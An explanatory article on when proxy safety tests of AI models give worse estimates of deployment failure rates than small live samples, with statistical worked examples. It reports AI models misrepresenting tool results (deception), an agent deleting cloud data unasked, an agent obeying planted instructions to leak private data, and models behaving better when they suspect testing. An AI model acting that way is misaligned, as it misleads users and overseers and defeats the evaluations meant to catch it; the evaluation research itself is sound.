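# Negative transfer from proxy tests to estimates of deployment safety

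## What does it mean to borrow a safety estimate from a proxy test?

Negative transfer is a machine learning term for what happens when an analyst uses results from one setting to help estimate something in another, and the estimate gets worse. AI developers run this risk when they test a model before release on invented scenarios, hard prompts or old conversations, and treat the results as evidence about how it will behave with the public. This sometimes works well, but sometimes a few hundred real conversations would have given a better estimate than all the tests together.

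A developer may have to state how often a new chatbot will deceive its users when it has thousands of test results but few or no conversations between real users and the model. OpenAI was in roughly this position with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, except that it had also tried the model on some live traffic before release. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, therefore reports both test results and a figure from real use. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive when it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by misreporting what a tool had returned.

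| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts resembling those that had drawn out deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tasks with a broken tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks, many of them impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

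Someone with only the five tests could have estimated the new model's rate at anywhere from 5% to 89%. The rate rose from the old model to the new one on three of the tests, but fell by almost four fifths in live traffic. OpenAI found a partial explanation for the worst result. Some of the missing-image prompts demanded a specific format, such as only a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of reporting that the image was missing.

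### The terms and the arithmetic

The *target distribution* is the set of situations the estimate is about, here the conversations GPT-5.2 will have once the public is using it. A *source* is any dataset from another distribution whose results help to estimate something on the target, and a *proxy* is a source that stands in for deployment. All five tests are proxies. (Strictly, so is the live trial, since the people in it and the weeks it covered need not match what came later, but it is close enough to serve as the truth in what follows.)

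*Borrowing* means letting results from a source change the estimate for the target. An evaluator can pool the two sets of data, give the source less weight, or use the source to form a prior, an initial belief that the evaluator then revises using target data. An evaluator can also fit a relation between past test scores and past deployment rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the test scores and live rates of three earlier models, then used the line to predict the next model's live rate.

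The *failure rate* is the share of responses that show the failure, so 16 deceptive responses in 1,000 is a failure rate of 1.6%. If the developer can inspect only 200 live responses, it should expect about three deceptive ones, but one batch might contain one and the next six. *Variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance between the estimates from repeated samples and their mean. For a true rate p and n independent responses, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, which here is 0.9 percentage points. Inspecting four times as many responses would halve this error.

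*Bias* is the error that remains however large the sample grows. The prompts resembling past deceptions gave 5.4%, and ten million more of them would still give about 5.4%. The *proxy bias*, Δ, is the true value on the proxy minus the true value on the target, which here is about 5.4 − 1.6 = 3.8 percentage points.

The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it equals variance plus squared bias. With 10,000 of those prompts, the variance is only about 0.05 in squared percentage points, but the squared bias is 14.4, for a total of about 14.5. The *target-only estimate*, made from the 200 live responses alone, has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.8, so it is much more accurate than the estimate from 10,000 tests. With only ten live responses, the target-only figure would be 15.7, and the tests would give a slightly better estimate despite their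 bias. Negative transfer is borrowing that makes the estimate worse than one based on the target data alone, and the amount of bias needed to cause it depends on how much target data there is.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, it would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% intervals for the share of tasks flagged are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. These intervals account only for chance in which tasks were sampled, so even a very narrow interval from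 a proxy test can miss the true rate in deployment. OpenAI cautions that the figures are a signal about internal use and not a direct measure of safety with outside customers, because the two kinds of use differ.

### Two ways for a proxy to differ from deployment

This kind of bias has two sources that need different remedies. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) separates differences in P(X), the distribution of inputs, from differences in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input.

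Under *covariate shift*, only the mix of inputs differs between the test and deployment. Suppose a chatbot invents citations in 20% of legal research requests and 1% of all other requests. Legal research makes up half the requests in a test suite but only 2% of those in deployment. The failure rate will be 10.5% in the test and about 1.4% in deployment, although the model behaves identically on any given request. An evaluator who knows the deployment proportions can correct the estimate by reweighting the test results to match them, provided the suite contains every kind of request that matters.

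Under *conditional shift*, the same recorded input has a different chance of failure in the test than in deployment. For example, suppose a user asks the chatbot to look up today's price of copper. In deployment the browsing tool works, but in the test environment every call to it returns an error, and the model makes up a number. The prompt is the same in both settings, so reweighting the prompts can't correct for the difference. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to reason that it is. It can produce the same kind of shift if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

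The right label depends partly on what the evaluator records. If the evaluator logged whether the browsing tool was working, the copper example would become a covariate shift, and reweighting could correct for it as long as some of the tests had a working tool. Evaluators seldom record everything that affects a model's behaviour, and they may not know what to record.

Williams and colleagues separated two such components for GPT-5.4. They had the model continue conversations from an older model's deployment and from its own, in the same artificial environment, so that any difference came from the change in conversations. They then compared its replayed behaviour on its own conversations with its live behaviour, which isolated the effect of the environment. They call these prefix and environment fidelity error, which correspond roughly to covariate and conditional shift.

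### Why evaluators borrow anyway

Before deploying a model, a developer has no conversations from that deployment. It can get some by testing the model on a portion of live traffic, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, but this exposes real users to any problems the model has.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with plenty of live data. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. Evaluators use hard prompts because they raise the failure rate enough to count failures and compare models, but this also makes the measured rates biased estimates of the failure rate in deployment.

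Some failures are too harmful to provoke for real. An evaluator who runs a coding agent on live systems to see whether it will leak credentials or damage a database could cause the leak or the damage. The alternative is to test the agent in a copy of its environment, but Williams and colleagues note that an exact copy can be infeasible to build for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

### The usual proxies

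Written scenarios give evaluators the most control. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI filled a simulated message board with instructions urging agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. It gave each model a browsing task in the same environment and repeatedly revised the set-up to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. The 52% figure doesn't predict how often Sol would behave this way in ordinary use, because few agents will come across such a board.

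Adversarially selected prompts come from real use, but evaluators choose them because models handled them badly. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" consist of difficult conversations on which its existing models fell short, and the company states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Selection can also bias comparisons between models. In a separate test for the Astra card, attacker programs wrote prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why those models' lower scores are expected.

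Replayed conversations avoid this selection. In *deployment simulation*, evaluators keep the opening of a real past conversation and have the new model write the next response. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. It also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations, which should reproduce that model's live rates. The rates did not always match, and OpenAI concluded that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

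Outside researchers can't access private logs of this kind, but they can replay public ones. The best known is WildChat, a set of conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish. Those conversations are now old, and the models in them were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The proxy that takes the least work is an earlier or closely related model. A forecaster can assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one did, and Williams and colleagues use this assumption as a baseline. A forecaster can also borrow an estimate from another version of the same model. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model using more computation when answering. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

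### Rates, directions and rankings

An evaluator can borrow a rate (how often the model will fail), a direction (whether it will fail more or less often than the model it replaces) or a ranking of several models. The rate is the hardest to borrow, and it matters whenever someone has to plan for a certain amount of harm. Over a million responses, a rate of 1.6% means 16,000 deceptive ones, while the 25.6% from the coding test would mean 256,000. A decision about whether to replace the current model may need only the direction.

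A direction can survive a large bias, because a bias that is equal for both models cancels out:

change on the proxy = change in deployment + (Δ for the new model − Δ for the old model)

OpenAI's deception figures show both outcomes. For the prompts resembling past deceptions, Δ was 4.1 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.8 for GPT-5.2. The proxy overestimated both models' rates by nearly the same amount, so the fall of 6.4 points on the proxy was close to the fall of 6.1 in live traffic. For the coding tasks, Δ rose by 14.1 points, from 9.9 to 24.0, so the proxy showed a rise of 8.0 points even though the rate in live traffic fell by 6.1.

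A proxy test can also get the rate roughly right and the direction of change wrong. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues measured a rise in harassing content in live traffic from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 responses. On adversarially selected prompts, the failure rate also rose, from 19.0% to 21.0%, but these rates were some 330 times too high. Replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of two of the true ones, but they fell from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000. The real change was small, so getting its direction right matters little here, but whether a proxy counts as "accurate" depends on whether it is used to estimate the rate or the direction of change.

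To rank two models, a proxy test only has to show which is better, but to rank more, its bias must differ between any two models by less than the gap between them. Using WildChat, Williams and colleagues picked the better of two GPT-5-series models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave open whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. If WildChat suits OpenAI's models better than a rival's, the bias will not cancel when the two are compared.

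### Where the term comes from

The term "negative transfer" comes from psychology, where it means that old learning interferes with new learning. For example, a driver used to a manual gearbox reaches for the clutch in an automatic car, which doesn't have one. In laboratory studies in the 1950s and 1960s, memorising one list of word pairs made people slower to learn a second list that changed the pairings.

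Machine-learning researchers took up transfer in the 1990s under names such as "learning to learn", and the organisers of a 1995 workshop were already asking how to predict when it would help or hurt. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) calls harmful transfer a long-standing problem. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues demonstrated it in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005) with a program that predicted whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. Their data covered 3,966 decisions by 21 people, eight in a military exercise and 13 at universities. They trained the program on 2 to 32 examples from one person and all the examples from one or more others. Compared with using the person's own examples alone, borrowing from similar people improved the predictions and borrowing from dissimilar people worsened them, even though the program could learn to treat the people as different. Both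 effects shrank as the number of the person's own examples grew.

Five years later Pan and Yang observed that most research dealt with what to transfer and how, and assumed that source and target were related. They described *when* to transfer as an important open issue. Later work formally defined when transfer does harm by comparing the error with and without the source.

In a safety evaluation, negative transfer worsens an estimated rate rather than a trained predictor, but the difficulty that Rosenstein and colleagues identified still applies. They wanted to use very few target examples to detect harmful borrowing, because anyone with many has little need to borrow. A developer about to release a model may have no target examples.

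## When does borrowed data make an estimate worse?

To say that borrowing has made an estimate worse, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a comparison that later papers have taken up. They run one algorithm, A, with both the source data S and the target data T, then run it again with the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

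R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where R is the expected error on the target and ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. They call the left side minus the right side the *negative transfer gap*, so a positive gap means that the source did harm.

The test for negative transfer compares the same algorithm, A, with and without the source data. Comparing A with the best algorithm that uses only target data would count a bad algorithm that ignores the source as a case of negative transfer, simply because it is bad. Comparing the best algorithm with the source to the best one without it would never show negative transfer, because the best algorithm can always ignore a harmful source. The harm therefore depends on how someone uses the data. In a safety evaluation, A might add up all the failures and divide by the number of responses, in which case A(∅, T) is the failure rate in the live sample.

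The definition is less useful to a developer that has no live conversations. Its target-only estimate is an uninformed guess that almost any test will beat, so Wang and colleagues consider negative transfer unlikely. But developers usually have some expectation, perhaps based on the previous model, and a misleading test can make a good expectation worse. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, use this prior belief as the baseline. They define negative transfer as a failure of the source data to raise, on average, the log of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth. They show that this can happen when the learner is wrong about influences that exist only in the source. For example, if a test environment has a broken browsing tool and the evaluator assumes it works, the evaluator will blame the model for failures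 that the tool caused.

### What makes the harm larger

Wang and colleagues argue that the harm from borrowed data depends on how far its distribution diverges from the target's, how much labelled target data there is, and which algorithm combines the two. They tested this with eight transfer methods on four sets of images.

In one experiment, a neural network learned to recognise 31 kinds of object in photos from a digital SLR camera (the target), with product photos from Amazon as the source. The network was domain-adversarial, meaning that it learned features that look alike in both sets of photos. The researchers altered each Amazon photo with a chosen probability, for instance by rotating it or adding noise, and independently gave it a random label with the same probability. They also varied how many of the target training photos had labels. The table gives the negative transfer gap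 in percentage points of accuracy.

| Share of target training photos with labels | No corruption | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.7 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

Without any target labels, even the most corrupted source helped, because predictions made without it were about as accurate as guessing. When half the target photos were labelled, adding even the clean Amazon photos lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 84.5%. The same source can therefore help an evaluator who has little target data but harm one who has more.

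The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. With a corruption probability of 0.7 and 10% of the target photos labelled, borrowing data from Amazon lowered one older method's score by 20.5 points but raised the score of a method that generates its own training images by 7.2 points.

The kind of divergence seems to matter too. When the researchers created a covariate shift by corrupting the source images but leaving their labels correct, none of the three methods they tried suffered negative transfer, even with every source image corrupted. This is weak evidence that covariate shift is harmless, because they chose two very similar sets of photos. The result also concerns trained classifiers, which can learn to recognise an object despite the noise. A raw failure rate involves no such learning, so the wrong mix of prompts will still bias it.

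### The error of a pooled estimate

For a failure rate, the effect of borrowing follows from a few lines of algebra. Let ω be the weight on the proxy, between 0 and 1:

pooled estimate = (1 − ω) × target-only estimate + ω × proxy estimate

Let σₜ be the *standard error* (the square root of the variance) of the target-only estimate and σₚ that of the proxy estimate. The target-only estimate is right on average and the proxy estimate is off by Δ, so the pooled estimate is off by ωΔ. The two samples are independent, so the variance of the pooled estimate is (1 − ω)²σₜ² + ω²σₚ². Adding the squared bias gives

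mean squared error = (1 − ω)²σₜ² + ω²σₚ² + ω²Δ²

Borrowing helps if this is less than σₜ², the mean squared error of the target-only estimate. Subtracting (1 − ω)²σₜ² from both sides and dividing by ω² turns this condition into

Δ² < (2/ω − 1)σₜ² − σₚ²

The *break-even bias* is the value of Δ at which the two sides are equal. An evaluator who adds up the counts gives the proxy a weight, ω, equal to its share of all responses. If proxy responses vastly outnumber live ones, ω is close to 1 and σₚ is close to 0, so the condition becomes |Δ| < σₜ. **With abundant proxy data, the break-even bias is therefore about one standard error of the target-only estimate.**

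The GPT-5.2 prompts had a bias of 3.8 points, so they gave a worse estimate than 200 live responses, whose standard error was 0.9 points, but a slightly better one than ten live responses, whose standard error was 4.0 points.

For rare failures, the standard error as a fraction of the true rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures expected in the live sample. With 100 expected failures, a proxy can be off by about 10% of the true rate before it makes the estimate worse, and with eight it can be off by about 35%.

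A smaller weight makes borrowing safer but less useful. At ω = 0.2, an abundant proxy can be off by three standard errors before it does harm, but even a perfect one can reduce the typical error by only a fifth. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the weight that minimises the mean squared error. For independent samples it is

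ω* = σₜ² / (Δ² + σₜ² + σₚ²)

An evaluator who used this weight would never suffer negative transfer, because the weight shrinks towards zero as the bias grows. But it depends on Δ, which the evaluator doesn't know. The obvious way to estimate Δ is to subtract the target-only estimate from the proxy estimate, but the difference is at least as noisy as the target-only estimate. A bias near the break-even point is therefore about the same size as the noise, and an evaluator with a small live sample will often fail to detect it.

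Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods that estimate the bias and adjust for it. In a typical setting, most did worst when the bias was about three to five standard errors, which was large enough to add error but still hard to detect. The error from simple pooling, by contrast, keeps growing with the bias. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) shows that someone who knew the size of the bias could do nearly as well as possible by pooling all the data when the bias is below a threshold and ignoring the biased source when it is above.

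The same trade-off appears when researchers pool data to fit a model rather than to estimate a rate. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) analyses linear regression and finds that borrowing helps most when the target data is noisy, the source is precise, and the source and target relationships are close. Adding more source data reduces the harm from noise in the source but not the harm from the mismatch between the two relationships.

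### An example with 400 live conversations

Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of its deployment conversations. An evaluator has 400 deployment conversations that people have labelled as failures or not, and 10,000 labelled proxy conversations. The evaluator pools the counts, which gives the proxy data a weight of ω = 10,000/10,400, or about 0.96.

The target-only estimate has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98/400, so its standard error is 0.70 percentage points. If the failure rate on the proxy is 1%, then Δ is −1 point and the pooled estimate is too low by 0.96 points on average. The square of this bias is 0.925, and the variance of the pooled estimate adds only 0.010, so the mean squared error is about 0.934. Its square root, the *root mean squared error*, is 0.97 points, which is about 40% larger than the error without the 10,000 extra conversations.

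| True failure rate on the proxy | Average estimate | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy used | 2.00% | 0.70 |
| 2.0% | 2.00% | 0.14 |
| 1.5% | 1.52% | 0.50 |
| 1.0% | 1.04% | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.56% | 1.44 |
| 3.0% | 2.96% | 0.98 |

An unbiased proxy would cut the error by four fifths, and one with a rate of 1.5% would still cut it by more than a quarter. Borrowing makes the estimate worse when the proxy rate is below about 1.28% or above about 2.71%, which is a bias of more than roughly 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

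The harm at 1% comes from giving the proxy data too much weight. With the optimal weight of about 0.33, the same data would have reduced the error to 0.57 points. Simple pooling would also have helped if the evaluator had used fewer proxy conversations, because each one increases the proxy's share of the total. Adding 200 of them to the 400 live ones lowers the error to 0.62 points, but adding more than about 575 makes the pooled estimate less accurate than one from the live data alone.

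The amount of live data matters just as much. With 100 live conversations, the standard error is 1.4 points, and even the 1% proxy improves the estimate. With 1,600, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, and the 1.5% proxy, which was useful before, makes the estimate worse.

### False confidence

Pooling can also make an estimate look much more certain than it is. Suppose the proxy rate is 0.5% and both samples contain the expected number of failures, eight live and 50 on the proxy. The pooled estimate is 58/10,400, or 0.56%. The usual formula treats all 10,400 conversations as a random sample from deployment and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 0.7%. The true rate is 2%, almost 20 standard errors above the pooled estimate. The 400 live conversations alone would give an interval of about 1% to 4%, which is wide but contains the true rate.

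With 100,000 proxy conversations instead of 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.46% to 0.55% and is slightly further from the true value.

Borrowing can improve an estimate and still produce an interval that usually misses the true rate. With a proxy rate of 1.5%, the typical error falls from 0.70 to 0.50 percentage points, so the transfer is positive by mean squared error. But the average interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.8%, and such intervals would contain the true rate of 2% only about 3% of the time. An evaluator who needs a single best guess should therefore borrow from this proxy, but should not rely on the pooled interval for an upper limit on the failure rate.

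The same mistake has occurred in large surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but by May 2021 the survey's estimate was 17 points too high. A random sample of only about nine people would have a typical error that large when estimating a share near 50%. Estimates from a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the true figure.

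The paper calls this an instance of the "Big Data Paradox", in which a larger sample narrows the confidence interval and so magnifies the effect of any bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, and one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14. The smaller survey was also biased, so good recruitment matters more than a small sample.

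In medicine, false confidence from borrowed data can make a useless treatment look effective. Researchers sometimes add control patients from earlier trials to a new trial's control group. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* simulated this for a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate. When the trials matched, pooling increased statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, by 11.2%. When they differed, the false positive rate rose to between 7.2% and 42.2%, depending on the scenario.

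### When underestimates cost more

Mean squared error penalizes an estimate that is one point too low as much as one that is one point too high. In safety work, underestimating a failure rate is usually worse. A developer that does so may release the model without a safeguard it needed, and learn of the mistake only after users have been harmed. A developer that overestimates the rate may delay the release, add monitoring that the model didn't need, or even keep a worse old model in service. But it can often correct the overestimate with more testing before anyone gets hurt.

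Squared error can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the evaluator has 400 live conversations, and the model never fails in the 10,000 proxy conversations. Pooling the two sets lowers the root mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.10 percentage points, so it counts as positive transfer. But the pooled estimate averages about 0.004%, or 1/26 of the true rate. The live sample is so small that its estimate has a larger squared error than an estimate close to zero.

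Statisticians deal with this by using an asymmetric *loss function*, a rule that assigns a cost to each possible error. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) gives the example of predicting high water levels, and describes a loss called linex, short for "linear exponential":

L(u) = exp(cu) − cu − 1

Here u is the estimate minus the truth, and c is negative when underestimates are worse. If c is −1 and u is in percentage points, an estimate two points too low has almost four times the loss of one two points too high. When c is close to zero, the loss is close to squared error. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) also applies linex to floods, for which preparation often costs much less than recovery. Making c more negative makes the predicted flood peak deliberately too high.

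Suppose the evaluator in the 400-conversation example still squares each error but counts underestimates ten times as heavily as overestimates. The tolerable bias for a proxy milder than deployment falls from 0.72 to 0.50 points, so the 1.5% proxy, which clearly helped before, now only breaks even. For a proxy harsher than deployment, the tolerable bias rises from 0.71 to 1.63 points, so a 3.6% proxy would still be worth using. In the rare-failure example, the proxy with no failures becomes slightly harmful.

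Even an evaluator who cared only about underestimates could still tolerate a bias of nearly 0.5 points from a mild proxy here, because the target-only estimate is also too low almost half the time. The bigger change is that harsh proxies become much safer to borrow from than mild ones of equal bias.

This favours tests that exaggerate failures, but only within limits. All five of OpenAI's deception tests overestimated GPT-5.2's rate in live traffic, by between 3.8 and 87 points, and most would exaggerate too much to be pooled with a few hundred live responses under any reasonable penalty. The replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 came much closer to the true rate of harassing content but underestimated it, so a proxy that is closer to deployment can still err in the more harmful direction.

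### When a wrong assumption still helps

An ecology simulation shows how source data can be inaccurate for the target and still improve the estimate. Wildlife agencies often track fish populations by counting the fish they catch per hour, but the catch also depends on how easy the fish are to catch that day. Studies that mark and recapture fish can measure this, but cost too much to run everywhere. Collins, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer learning*, estimated how conditions such as streamflow affect the chance of catching a fish in one population, then used the result to correct ordinary counts from another.

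The researchers simulated a source population with an effect of −2, meaning that fish became harder to catch as the condition increased. When the target population had the same effect, the correction reduced the typical error in the estimated number of fish from 1,015 to 148. The researchers then violated the assumption of equal effects by giving the target a stronger or weaker effect.

| True effect in the target population | Error without borrowing | Error with borrowing | 95% intervals containing the true trend, without borrowing | With borrowing |
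|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1,597 | 634 | 7% | 35% |
| −1 | 651 | 591 | 49% | 43% |

The assumed effect was wrong by one unit in both cases, and the error after borrowing was about the same, but the error from ignoring the effect differed. Ignoring an effect of −3 causes a large error, so a correction that was too weak still removed most of it. Ignoring an effect of −1 causes a smaller error, and the borrowed correction overshot by as much as it was meant to fix. The estimated number of fish became slightly more accurate, but the intervals for the trend over time contained the truth six percentage points less often. That drop could be chance if the researchers ran 100 simulations, as they did for their main scenarios.

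The comparison for fish numbers differs slightly from the one Wang and colleagues define, because Collins and colleagues also used the source data to convert the uncorrected counts into numbers of fish. The trend estimate doesn't depend on this conversion, so it gives the cleaner test, and it is the estimate that borrowing appeared to make worse.

Collins and colleagues suggest that borrowing may help as long as the effect has the same sign in both populations, but their results give some reason to doubt this. If the true effect were −0.5, correcting for an effect of −2 would overshoot by 1.5 units, while no correction would leave an error of 0.5. They did not test an effect that weak or one with the opposite sign.

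## How can a source be screened against a small sample from the target?

An evaluator with some labelled conversations from deployment can try to judge a proxy's bias by comparing failures in those conversations with failures on the proxy. A *screen* is a rule for deciding, before borrowing from a source, whether it is close enough to the target to use. With few deployment conversations the comparison is noisy, so a screen will sometimes accept a harmful proxy or reject a useful one.

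### Testing for a difference before pooling

Medical statisticians can use a simple screen called *test-then-pool* to decide whether to add control patients from earlier trials to a new one. They first test whether the earlier control patients had different outcomes from the new ones. If the difference is statistically significant, they discard the earlier patients' data. Otherwise they pool the two groups as if all the patients had been in the new trial. For yes-or-no outcomes, the test can be Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, as in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*.

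Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are close. The researcher starts by assuming they are the same and rejects that only if the data would then be surprising, and with few patients hardly any result is surprising. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of botox for muscle stiffness in children's legs. The estimated benefit was 0.10 on a clinical score, compared with 0.20 in an earlier trial in adults, each with a standard error of about 0.10. The difference is far from significant, so a researcher using test-then-pool would combine the trials. But a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.38, so the drug might help adults and do nothing for children.

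The earlier chatbot example, with 400 live conversations and 10,000 from a proxy, shows how often a harmful proxy passes the screen. Suppose the failure rate is 2% in deployment and 1% on the proxy, a gap large enough for pooling to make the estimate worse. The evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether the failure rate is higher in deployment, since the aim is to catch proxies that are too mild.

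With 10,000 proxy conversations, the evaluator can treat the proxy rate as known. If the live rate were also 1%, the 400 live conversations would contain four failures on average. The count would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and would reach eight or more 5.1% of the time and nine or more 2.1% of the time. A cutoff of eight would slightly exceed the 5% limit, so the evaluator rejects the proxy at nine or more failures. But the live rate is actually 2%, so the expected number of failures is eight, and the harmful proxy passes about 59% of the time.

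A proxy with a failure rate of 0.5% does more damage when pooled, but it is easier to detect. The evaluator would expect two failures and reject the proxy at six or more. About 19% of the time, the evaluator would see five or fewer and accept a proxy with a quarter of the true failure rate.

The table repeats the calculation for other proxies and also gives the resulting root mean squared error. With the live conversations alone, the error is 0.70 points.

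| True failure rate on the proxy | Chance of passing the test | Error if always pooled (points) | Error with test-then-pool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 97% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 1.5% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.0% | 59% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 19% | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.83 | 0.71 |

Testing prevents most of the harm from the mildest proxies, but it does little to reduce the harm from the 1% proxy, which causes the largest error in the last column. It also loses most of the benefit of the 1.5% proxy, even though that proxy passes 82% of the time. The evaluator rejects it only when the live sample contains 11 or more failures, an estimate of at least 2.75%, and pooling would have corrected these unlucky samples the most. Gordon and Schuler (2025) make a related criticism in *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials*. A test can detect a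 real difference that causes only a small bias, and the researcher then throws away useful data.

Rejecting a proxy also biases the live estimate that is left. The evaluator rejects the 1% proxy only after seeing nine or more live failures, so the live estimates in those cases average about 2.7%, although the true rate is 2%. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of trials that use outside control patients, warns that any later analysis has to account for the screening test.

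Testing at a higher significance level would let fewer bad proxies through. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, note that researchers can choose the level to reflect how much they already trust the outside data. At a 25% level, the 1% proxy would pass 19% of the time instead of 59%, but the evaluator would also reject a perfect proxy 18% of the time instead of 3%.

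Collecting more live data makes a given bias easier to detect, but it also means that smaller biases do harm. With about 1,300 live conversations, the evaluator would reject the 1% proxy nine times in ten. But the live estimate would then be so precise that a bias of only 0.4 points would do harm, and such a small bias would be hard to detect. A proxy at the break-even bias of about one standard error passes a one-sided 5% test about 74% of the time, whatever the size of the live sample.

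### What an equivalence test demands

In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator starts by assuming that the live and proxy rates differ by at least a chosen margin, and pools the data only if they rule this out. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the live rate is higher than the proxy rate by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it is lower by that much. The procedure limits the chance of accepting a distant source, which an ordinary test for a difference doesn't do because it starts by assuming that the rates are equal.

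With a small live sample, the demand can be impossible to meet. Suppose the evaluator sets the margin at 0.7 percentage points, roughly the break-even bias, and the proxy is perfect, so its rate and the live rate are both 2%. Ruling out a live rate of 2.7% requires at most five failures in the 400 live conversations, and ruling out 1.3% requires at least ten. No sample can meet both requirements, so even a perfect proxy always fails. An evaluator worried only about underestimates could drop the second requirement, but the perfect proxy would still pass only 19% of the time.

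If the margin stayed at 0.7 points, the evaluator would need about 3,400 live conversations for a perfect proxy to pass 80% of the time. But those conversations alone would give a standard error of 0.24 points, so a bias of 0.7 points would be nearly three times the break-even value. The evaluator can therefore show that the proxy is within the margin only when the margin is too wide to guarantee that borrowing helps.

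Clinical researchers use wider margins. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) gives a margin of 0.25 or 0.30 standard deviations of the outcome, at which the bell curves for the two groups of patients overlap by about 90%. Such a margin makes sense for an outcome like blood pressure, but not for rare failures. A yes-or-no outcome with a 2% rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a margin of 0.25 standard deviations is 3.5 points. With that margin, a proxy on which the chatbot never failed would pass the screen about 45% of the time.

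A source that rightly passes can still be biased by up to the margin. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, point out that an earlier equivalence-based method for trials did not specify how the final analysis should allow for this bias. They use resampling to estimate how large an apparent treatment effect the remaining difference between control groups could produce, and they count only larger effects as evidence. They also compare whole distributions of outcomes, because two groups can have the same average and still differ. Comparing distributions would matter for an evaluator who scores the severity of each failure, but not for one who only counts failures, since the failure rate then determines the whole distribution.

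Fauvel and colleagues simulated both kinds of test-then-pool, along with about a dozen other ways to borrow outside data, in six cases based on real drugs. They tried significance levels from 1% to 80% for the difference test and several margins for the equivalence test. Test-then-pool often performed poorly, though no method was best on every criterion. One of the better methods gave the outside data a fixed, reduced weight and included no check for bias.

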